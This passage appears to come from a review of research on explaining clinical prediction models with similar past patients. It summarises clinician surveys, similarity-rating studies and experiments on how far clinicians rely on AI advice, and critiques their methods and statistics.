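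The researchers checked beforehand that none of the survey's examples contained obviously incorrect or irrelevant information. Nobody would do this on a ward, so the survey made all four explanations look better than they would in practice. The check may have helped the free-text rationales most, because a language model can state an invented reason as fluently as a real one. Participants also judged time savings only for their favourite explanation, so the survey cannot be used to estimate how long clinicians need to read three past notes.

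### A study of 39 clinicians and a ward model

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations for a ward model, which uses measurements taken over time rather than a single block of text like an admission note. The model was a network trained in the same way as that of Kotula and colleagues. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians from two American university health systems assessed five artificial patients, made by slightly altering the records of real high-risk patients, and saw three explanations for each.

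Feature attribution scored the most important measurements. A counterfactual showed which measurements would have to differ for the patient to fall out of the top 5% of risk. A rule listed conditions sufficient for the warning, such as a lactate above 1.4 and a breathing rate above 20. The first three columns give average agreement on a scale from −2 to +2. The last gives the average number of changes participants made to their own list of the five most important measurements.

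| Explanation | Increased trust in the model | Improved understanding of the model | Was easy to understand | Changes to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Rule | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Attribution scored highest on every measure, but its lead in trust was only about 0.2 points. When participants rated the three types in general at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically reliable. Of the 39 participants, 18 wanted to see several types together, and 30 preferred a short list of the top few measurements to a complete list.

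Brown and colleagues did not test similar patients as explanations. The counterfactuals were the closest to this, because the program built them with values from another patient in the training data. But participants saw only the three to five altered measurements, not the patient the values came from. Their lukewarm ratings of the counterfactuals therefore don't show what clinicians would think of a real contrast patient with a history and an outcome.

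The two studies suggest that clinicians like brief explanations that show which inputs mattered. Neither study compared attribution with similar patients on measurements over time, so they don't show that attribution would work better for a ward model. A few aligned timelines may be much quicker to read than three admission notes. Clinicians also wanted several types of explanation, so similar patients could be an addition, but their preference for short lists suggests that only a few could be included.

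Profession may matter too. Physicians in the 2026 study considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses did not change their view. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because physicians diagnose and plan treatment, whereas nurses more often follow set protocols. Past cases would presumably be most useful for diagnosis and treatment, but Hou and Wang's survey included only three physicians. Both studies mainly recorded opinions, and neither measured whether decisions about patients improved.

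### Needs that come up in interviews

Interviews about prediction tools rarely mention similar patients, but they show what clinicians need from any explanation. Clinicians most often ask for help deciding what to do. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output, while the experts talked more about technical characteristics and accuracy. In Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, ten of 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in blood pressure, rather than routine facts such as length of stay.

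Similar patients can partly meet this need. They can suggest a complication to look for, as the leak did in the invented surgical example, and show what staff did next, but they can't show that the same treatment would work again. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, found a similar problem with counterfactuals. The 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff they interviewed valued counterfactuals as a guide to action, but the researchers warn that using them to choose treatment requires care. Clinicians in Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, asked for suggested follow-up tests and links to guidelines. Showing the relevant guideline beside the past patients would give clinicians a safer basis for action than showing the patients alone.

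Explanations also have to fit into the working day. A clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, would open an explanation only if the predicted risk differed from their own impression of the patient. An interface could easily show similar patients only when the clinician clicks a button. But a clinician who opens the list because they disagree with the prediction needs to see evidence for and against it, which outcome-matched retrieval would not supply.

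Clinicians have more time to examine similar cases in a tumour board, where specialists from several fields plan a patient's cancer treatment, than when responding to a ward alarm. *VISTA Architect* (2026) describes a system for these meetings. One module searches 1,180 patients for similar ones with known outcomes. It scores three aspects of similarity separately and lets users change how much each counts, so a board discussing drug treatment can use different neighbours from one discussing surgery. The developers present the module as a demonstration, not a finished product.

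The main drawback of explaining predictions by similar patients on a busy ward is the time it takes to read the cases. Seven of the 14 clinicians interviewed by Rahman and colleagues wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. Haas and colleagues recommend showing a quick overview first and details on request. For similar patients, the overview could be a single line with the number of close matches and their outcomes, with the records available on request.

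Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, listed 20 things a clinician might want to know about a computer's diagnosis and asked six Dutch paediatricians how important each was. Five of the 20 concerned other cases, including a typical patient with the diagnosis and very different patients who had received the same one. The researchers then designed a chart that draws each patient as a line across four features. Users can adjust the range on each feature to hide patients outside it. The chart fits many patients on one screen and lets the doctor decide what counts as similar, but its four features leave out most of a patient's trajectory.

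Clinicians also want evidence, sometimes about the tool rather than the patient in front of them. Nine of the 14 clinicians in Australia said their trust would depend on proof that the tool worked, for instance in a hospital like their own. Five past patients can't provide that proof. The model's earlier predictions for a larger group of neighbours come closer, and Schoonderwoerd and colleagues list the system's performance on similar cases for this purpose.

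Similar patients are better suited to providing another kind of evidence, an account of how an illness develops over time. When the system that Zhu and colleagues tested was being developed, clinicians rejected fixed risk scores because they didn't show how the disease was progressing. The developers responded with a chart of the patient's own risk over time. Past patients' records could add to this by showing several ways the illness might continue.

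Explanations can also contradict one another. Rahman and colleagues showed participants a correct warning explained by two attribution methods, which named different main causes. Most were not troubled, because they would examine the patient anyway, although three said that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. Clinicians may be less tolerant of such conflicts when the warning is wrong, which the study did not test. Similar patients found after the prediction can't show which attribution is right, because they may not reflect the model's reasons either. But if half of them recovered and half died, the doctor learns that the outlook is uncertain, which two conflicting lists of causes do not show.

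No single display is likely to satisfy every clinician. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, senior clinicians probed the data to challenge the system, while junior ones used it more to organise their own analysis. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), pairs of Italian clinicians rated the same explanations of whether a Covid-19 patient needed a hospital bed. No pair reached even moderate agreement on how understandable or useful the explanations were.

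### How experts judge the retrieved patients

Clinicians disagree about similarity too, which makes it hard to establish whether a search has found the right patients. Researchers usually measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce.

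In *Using Domain Knowledge and Data-Driven Insights for Patient Similarity Analytics* (2021), Oei, Fang and colleagues asked two physicians in Singapore to judge similarity for 80 patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or abnormal blood fats. For each patient, the physicians had to pick the ten most similar from a shuffled list of 20, ten retrieved by the patient-similarity program and ten drawn at random. Kappa between the physicians was 0.66. Because each had to choose exactly half the list, chance agreement was 50%, so they agreed on 83% of the listed patients. On average, one physician picked about 8.6 of the ten patients the program had retrieved, and the other picked about 9.3.

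These results are good, but the test was easy. Telling a close match from a random patient is much simpler than telling it from a fairly close one, and the physicians could not point out better matches elsewhere in the library. The program's measure of similarity was also simplified. It was learned from pairs of patients that the two physicians had labelled as similar or dissimilar, and Oei and colleagues discarded every pair on which the physicians disagreed.

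In the study by Pikoula and colleagues, two respiratory consultants had the harder task of ranking the best matches from four methods. Kappa for their full rankings was between 0.13 and 0.24, depending on the method. They also had to name at least one best and one worst match each time, so a match could be ranked best even if all four were poor.

Ratings on an absolute scale avoid that problem. Zelina and colleagues collected such ratings from three oncologists, who could also mark a pair as impossible to compare. But an early version of the researchers' own program had chosen the candidates for each patient (two similar, one neutral and two dissimilar), so the oncologists never judged anyone it had missed.

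Agreement can be much higher when the questions are concrete. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026) matches medical images from published case reports in which one report cites the other. A medical physicist and a resident physician checked whether the images in each of 163 pairs shared an image type, body part and diagnosis. Their overall verdicts agreed for 92.6% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.70. The kappa in the Singapore study was nearly as high, at 0.66, even though raw agreement there was almost ten points lower. The kappas are close because most of the image pairs were good matches, which raised chance agreement to about 75%. Kappas from different studies are therefore a poor guide to which task the raters found easier.

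### Shared diagnoses and outcomes as substitutes

Expert time is expensive, so many researchers use labels already in the data to judge similarity. *MedHEB* (2026), a benchmark for medical embeddings, gives a retrieved case 1 point for the same diagnosis, 0.5 for a different diagnosis in the same category and 0 for an unrelated one. Where the data include stages of severity, it gives 1 point for the same stage, 0.5 for a difference of one stage and 0.25 for a difference of two. Under the diagnosis score, a man going home after pneumonia is a perfect match for a man on a ventilator with the same disease. The severity score would separate them, but many records contain no such stages, and neither score accounts for treatment.

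In *MedHEB*, clinicians also compare the top three results from two models side by side, without knowing which model produced which list. For each of 530 searches, the clinician chooses the list that better helps interpret the case, or declares a tie. Like the consultants' rankings, this comparison shows which model is better but not whether either is good enough to use.

A shared outcome is a weaker substitute. Oei and colleagues counted a retrieved patient as relevant if that patient and the query patient later had the same complication outcome, including no complication. They report that 9,412 of 169,434 patients had complications. At that rate, two patients chosen at random would match about 90% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the rate as 28.8%, which would lower the chance of a random match to 59%.

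Another weakness of their score is that it compares the order of the ten retrieved patients with the best possible order of the same ten, so a list with one matching patient in first place and nine who don't match would score perfectly. Judging relevance by outcome also penalises a search when it returns a clinically similar patient who fared differently, although that may be the case a doctor most needs to see.

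Researchers use such substitutes because, as *MED-COPILOT* notes, there is no gold-standard dataset of similar patients. Building one from patient records is harder than building one from images in published case reports. Privacy rules prevented Zelina and colleagues from sharing the records their oncologists had rated, and hospital records have no citations linking one patient to another. Raters would also need to know the purpose of the comparison. Zelina and colleagues plan to rate more patients and define some of their categories more precisely, hoping the oncologists will agree more often.

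## Do clinicians decide better when they see similar cases?

A doctor may like a list of similar patients and still follow a wrong prediction because of it, so researchers have to measure decisions to find out whether a display helps. They usually choose cases with a known answer, include some that the model gets wrong, and record what clinicians decide with and without the model's output. Researchers have shown clinicians similar cases in several such experiments, mostly with medical images, and the results are mixed.

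### Measuring reliance

Clinicians rely on a system appropriately when they follow its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Following wrong outputs is over-reliance, and rejecting correct ones is under-reliance. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini call these two errors misuse and disuse, and consider them a critical barrier to using AI for second opinions in diagnosis.

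When clinicians give a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which divides the shift towards the advice by the initial distance from it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 20%, the model gives 60%, and the doctor settles on 50%. She has moved 30 of the 40 points toward the model's estimate, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. If she gives correct and wrong advice the same weight of 0.75, she is relying on the model without telling its good predictions from its bad ones.

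A doctor who agrees with a wrong yes-or-no prediction may have held that view before she saw it, so her final answer alone can mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) therefore compares people's first and final answers, using two measures from earlier research. The first is how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer. The second is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong. If a doctor is first wrong about ten patients and correct advice changes her mind about six, she scores 60% on the first measure. If she is first right about five others and keeps her answer about three despite wrong advice, she scores 60% on the second.

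### One similar patient and gestational diabetes

In a 2022 survey in Ireland, 25 practitioners (19 obstetricians, four dietitians and two midwives) estimated the risk of gestational diabetes for four pregnant women. For each woman, they made a first estimate, saw whether a model classed her as high or low risk, with an explanation, and then estimated again. The model used five facts from the first antenatal visit: age, weight, family history of diabetes, white cell count and stage of pregnancy.

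The explanation was a bar chart of SHAP values for two women and, for the other two, the most similar woman in the training data whose outcome matched the prediction. The model's prediction was correct for one woman in each pair and wrong for the other.

The practitioners moved towards the prediction with both SHAP and the similar patient, and the weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two explanations (p = 0.775). They showed no sign of appropriate reliance with either. With SHAP, they gave correct and wrong predictions similar weight (p = 0.429). With the similar patient, they gave wrong predictions more weight, although this could be chance (p = 0.206).

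Outcome-matched retrieval may partly explain this, because the similar patient supported the model's prediction even when it was wrong. A practitioner could have suspected a mistake only by noticing that the two women were not very alike.

Of the participants, 48% said they would want both feature contributions and a similar patient in practice, 40% wanted feature contributions alone, 4% the similar patient alone and 8% neither. One obstetrician objected that a single similar patient "does not predict the risk to our patient" and asked for a comparison with a large group. She was right about the statistics, because if one neighbour developed diabetes, the observed rate is 100% but the exact 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. Preferences didn't match behaviour, since participants who wanted only feature contributions took no more advice when they had them.

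The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the explanations. Nobody saw a prediction without an explanation, so it also can't show whether either explanation added anything to the prediction. The model gave only a category, which the researchers treated as advice of 0% or 100%. A practitioner who moved from 40% to 70% and one who moved from 90% to 95% would therefore both have a weight of 0.5, although the first moved six times as far. First estimates for the same woman varied widely, in one case from 5% to 80%, which would make any effect of the explanations harder to detect.

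### Similar X-rays and throat photographs

Larger experiments have used medical images, which a clinician can compare much faster than patient histories. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) asked 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, to diagnose 12 chest X-rays each. Some X-rays came with no AI output, some with only a predicted diagnosis, and some with a prediction and a heat map of the regions that influenced it. The rest came with a prediction and four X-rays that other physicians had labeled with the same diagnosis. About two thirds of the AI's predictions were correct.

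| What the physician saw | Correct diagnoses, AI right | Correct diagnoses, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 45% | 24% |
| Prediction only | 64% | 27% |
| Prediction and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Prediction and four X-rays | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues conclude that the retrieved X-rays improved accuracy. When the AI was right, accuracy was highest with the retrieved X-rays, but only five points higher than with the prediction alone, and each figure has a margin of error of at least 12 points. When the AI was wrong, the retrieved X-rays made no difference. The low scores in the last column don't show over-reliance, because those cases were harder and physicians did just as badly on them without any AI output.

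The four X-rays always showed the diagnosis the AI had predicted, so physicians could use them only to judge whether the patient's X-ray looked like that diagnosis. Averaged over the AI's right and wrong predictions, physicians who saw them were correct about 55% of the time, less often than the AI.

Another experiment from 2024 gave 220 American physicians simulated advice on chest X-rays. Some saw a box marking the suspicious region, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was correct, accuracy was 92.8% with the boxes and 85.3% with the typical X-rays. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with the boxes and 26.1% with the typical X-rays, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians also accepted advice faster with the boxes, whether it was right or wrong. The boxes may therefore have raised accuracy partly because physicians checked correct advice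 less.

The most favourable result for examples comes from Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. They showed 121 clinicians who treat patients remotely photographs of sore throats, with predictions from a mock-up of an AI system. Each clinician received one of three kinds of supporting information:

| Supporting information | Patients without strep correctly identified | Patients with strep correctly identified | Agreement with the AI |
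|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy figures | 77% | 62% | 69% |
| Feature contributions | 65% | 60% | 63% |
| Four example photographs | 90% | 62% | 76% |

Two of the example photographs resembled the patient's throat and had the same prediction, and the other two had the opposite prediction. The clinicians could therefore compare examples of both predictions, which the Irish practitioners and the physicians reading X-rays could not do. But the AI in this experiment was always right, so the clinicians who followed it most were bound to score best. Examples that persuaded people to accept any prediction, right or wrong, would have produced the same result.

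More accurate diagnoses did not clearly change what the clinicians planned to do. Clinicians shown examples would still have ordered a confirmatory test for 40% of the patients without strep, compared with 51% for clinicians shown feature contributions, and the difference was not significant. Each clinician saw only two patients without strep in this part of the experiment.

### Stroke therapists who learned about the model first

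Clinicians can also learn from similar cases how reliable a model is before they start using it. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI* with 16 therapists, who judged videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth. A neural network trained on recordings of 15 people judged the same movements.

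In one setup, therapists saw the network's assessment and its three most important features. In the other, they also had an interactive map of the training data to help them understand the network. The map showed the five nearest neighbours by default. For each neighbour, therapists could look up the person's condition, how well the network had performed, and how far human therapists had agreed. Every therapist used both setups and assessed eight exercises in each, first alone and then with the network. The researchers chose the exercises so that the network got half of them wrong.

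The table gives F-measures, multiplied by 100, before and after therapists saw the network's output.

| Exercises | Features only | Neighbours and features |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 84 to 88 | 87 to 88 |
| Network wrong | 79 to 68 | 86 to 79 |
| All | 81 to 78 | 86 to 84 |

When the network was wrong, therapists' performance fell by 7 points with neighbours and by 11 without them. Lee and colleagues interpret the smaller drop as better-calibrated reliance. But when the network was right, therapists also gained less with neighbours, 1 point instead of 4. With neighbours, they may have followed the network less often without getting better at judging when to follow it. The later scores are also hard to compare because the unaided scores already differed, at 86 and 81, before the network could affect decisions.

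The share of right decisions rose only from 88.9% to 89.6%, which is about one more right decision across 16 therapists with eight exercises each. The paper's discussion gives the increase as 2.7 percentage points, but its table gives 0.7. The results are also hard to reconcile. According to the shares of decisions, therapists who saw only features rejected nearly 90% of the network's wrong outputs, yet their F-measure on those exercises dropped to 68.

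Therapists took an average of 45 seconds per assessment with neighbours and 60 seconds without. This suggests that studying similar cases in advance need not slow decisions down, and it would suit a busy ward better than reading them during an alarm. Some participants were confused about how the interactive parts worked. The design is promising, but there is very little evidence so far that it improves decisions.

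### Ten sonographers and a prototype model

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested a prototype network, a model that bases its prediction on similarity to stored examples. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. They assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. In the first stage they worked without the model, in the second they saw its estimate, and in the third they also saw parts of training images that the model had matched to the new image.

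| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The predictions clearly helped, but the further improvement with explanations was not significant (p = 0.6), nor were the changes in the three measures of reliance. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice could also explain some of the improvement. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better by copying its estimates.

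Nicolson and colleagues define appropriate reliance by comparing the model's error with the participant's. Suppose a fetus is 210 days old, a sonographer first estimates 200, and the model predicts 190. If she then moves to 195, she has over-relied, because the model was further from the truth than she was. If the model had predicted 205 and she had stayed at 200, she would have under-relied, because the model would have been closer. This definition doesn't require a fixed limit for how close a prediction must be to count as correct, so it is useful for estimates such as age or length of stay.

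Participants varied widely around these averages. With explanations, one participant's error fell by 7.1 days and another's rose by 4.6, and four of the ten did worse than with predictions alone. Neither age, experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, so people seem to have had some sense of whether the explanations helped them. One participant who did worse said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

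Participants' confidence rose slightly but significantly when they saw the explanations, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Yet their average agreement that they would be comfortable using such software in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 over the whole study.

The study used images and an unusual task, since sonographers normally estimate a fetus's age by measuring it rather than by looking at its head. Some sonographers found that the matched regions were unrelated to the image in front of them. This problem could be worse with patient trajectories, where a resemblance is harder to see at a glance.

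### The model's record on similar cases

A display could leave out the similar patients and report only how often the model was right about them. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving physicians this kind of information. It cites an experiment with 272 participants in which showing accuracy on similar past cases improved decisions, but showing overall accuracy did not.

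The participants were not physicians. The experiment appears to be one from *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), in which American adults recruited online guessed whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. Each made 40 decisions based on facts such as age, education and working hours. The AI was right 80% of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
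| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, getting about 33 of the 40 decisions right instead of 31. Seeing the model's confidence helped at least as much as seeing its accuracy for similar people, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer showing that accuracy.

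To calculate accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the model's mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups, and participants saw only the share of correct predictions in the relevant group, not the individual people in it. The result therefore supports showing a doctor how often the model was right about similar patients, but the study did not test showing her their records.

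Showing the AI's accuracy for similar people helps only if that figure is a good guide to the case at hand. For half of the AI's mistakes, the researchers deliberately chose people for whom the figure was misleadingly high. Participants evidently believed the figure whether or not it was misleading. When it was too high, they had 1.9 times the odds of following the wrong prediction, compared with participants who saw only the prediction. When it was suitably low, they had 0.55 times the odds.

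In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, when the AI was wrong but confident, participants followed its wrong advice more often with the information than with no figure. Showing the model's confidence led to a larger increase (2.8 times the odds), but the difference between the two increases was not significant. *Beyond Confidence Scores* describes the information as especially valuable in this situation, which is a generous reading of these results.

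Participants also learned the right answer after every decision, so they could judge how much to trust the figures. A ward doctor may wait a day to learn whether a patient deteriorated, and by then treatment may have changed the outcome.

### Why the experiments disagree

Experiments outside medicine suggest some reasons for the mixed results. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people predicted incomes and classified short biographies while thinking aloud. Feature explanations led them to over-rely on the AI's wrong predictions. Examples reduced this over-reliance, and people who saw them did better than people working alone or the AI alone.

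Casolin and colleagues found something quite different with 274 people who identified birds in photographs. The AI was right in seven of 12 trials.

| Explanation | Switched to correct advice | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 89% | 7.2 points |
| Feature contributions | 33% | 84% | 4.1 points |
| Two similar photographs | 50% or just under | 79% | 7.3 points |
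| Both | 50% | 73% | 5.5 points |

People who saw similar photographs tended to follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate than people who saw only its prediction. The stroke therapists, by contrast, gained less when the AI was right and lost less when it was wrong.

One likely reason is that the examples showed different information. Chen and colleagues showed each example's true answer beside the AI's prediction, so participants could see that the AI had been wrong about similar cases. Casolin and colleagues left out both labels so that the examples wouldn't give more information than the feature explanations. A similar-looking bird without a label can make a prediction seem plausible but offers little reason to reject it. The same is true of similar patients whose outcomes always match the prediction. The two experiments also used different tasks and participants,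 so they don't prove that the labels caused the difference in results.

Thinking aloud may also have made people examine the examples more carefully than they otherwise would. Casolin and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which people checked explanations more often when checking was easy or when a right answer earned them more. Doctors have strong reasons to get decisions right but little time, and five patient histories take far longer to check than two photographs.

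What people already know also affects whether they accept a prediction. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study rejected predictions when they had a strong opinion about the answer, when an explanation relied on a feature they considered irrelevant, or when they had reason to think the AI was unreliable. A cardiologist could question a prediction of heart failure for all three reasons. Someone who knows nothing about birds has fewer ways to notice a mistake, so results from laypeople may understate how well specialists would use similar cases. But specialists can't be relied on to do better, since the Irish obstetricians knew the subject and still gave wrong predictions as much weight as correct ones.

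### What the experiments left out

None of these experiments used long patient histories from health records. The gestational diabetes model used five facts about each woman, the stroke model used a recording of a single exercise, and the others used an image or a short table. Clinicians could compare these cases without working out whether two patients had reached the same stage of illness or which treatments had affected their outcomes.

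None of the clinical experiments tested faulty retrieval, for example by pairing a correct prediction with badly matched patients or changing a neighbour's recorded outcome. Gomez and colleagues picked the similar photographs by hand. Casolin and colleagues included two trials in which one of the example birds did not match the AI's suggestion, too few to analyse separately. It is therefore unknown how often clinicians would notice the problems that missing tests, copied notes or a different hospital can cause in a list of neighbours.

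The participants made their decisions in experiments, where no other patients were waiting and their answers affected no one's care. None of the studies measured whether patients recovered faster, avoided intensive care or survived more often. The telehealth study came closest by asking clinicians what they would do next, but their answers were hypothetical.

Reliance is also harder to define for a ward model than for a diagnostic model. If the model gives a woman a 12% risk of deterioration and she stays well, neither the prediction nor a doctor who took it seriously was wrong. Researchers would have to judge decisions over many patients, for instance by checking whether doctors responded more often to alarms that preceded a deterioration than to other alarms.

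Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) make the broader objection in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when an AI system is useful to clinicians. In the invented surgical example, seeing a past patient with a leak might prompt the doctor to examine the woman's abdomen, even if the doctor's estimate of her risk stayed the same. The weight of advice would be 0, although the display had changed her care. Reliance scores cannot show how often similar patients have this effect, or how often they instead lead doctors to look for complications that aren't there.
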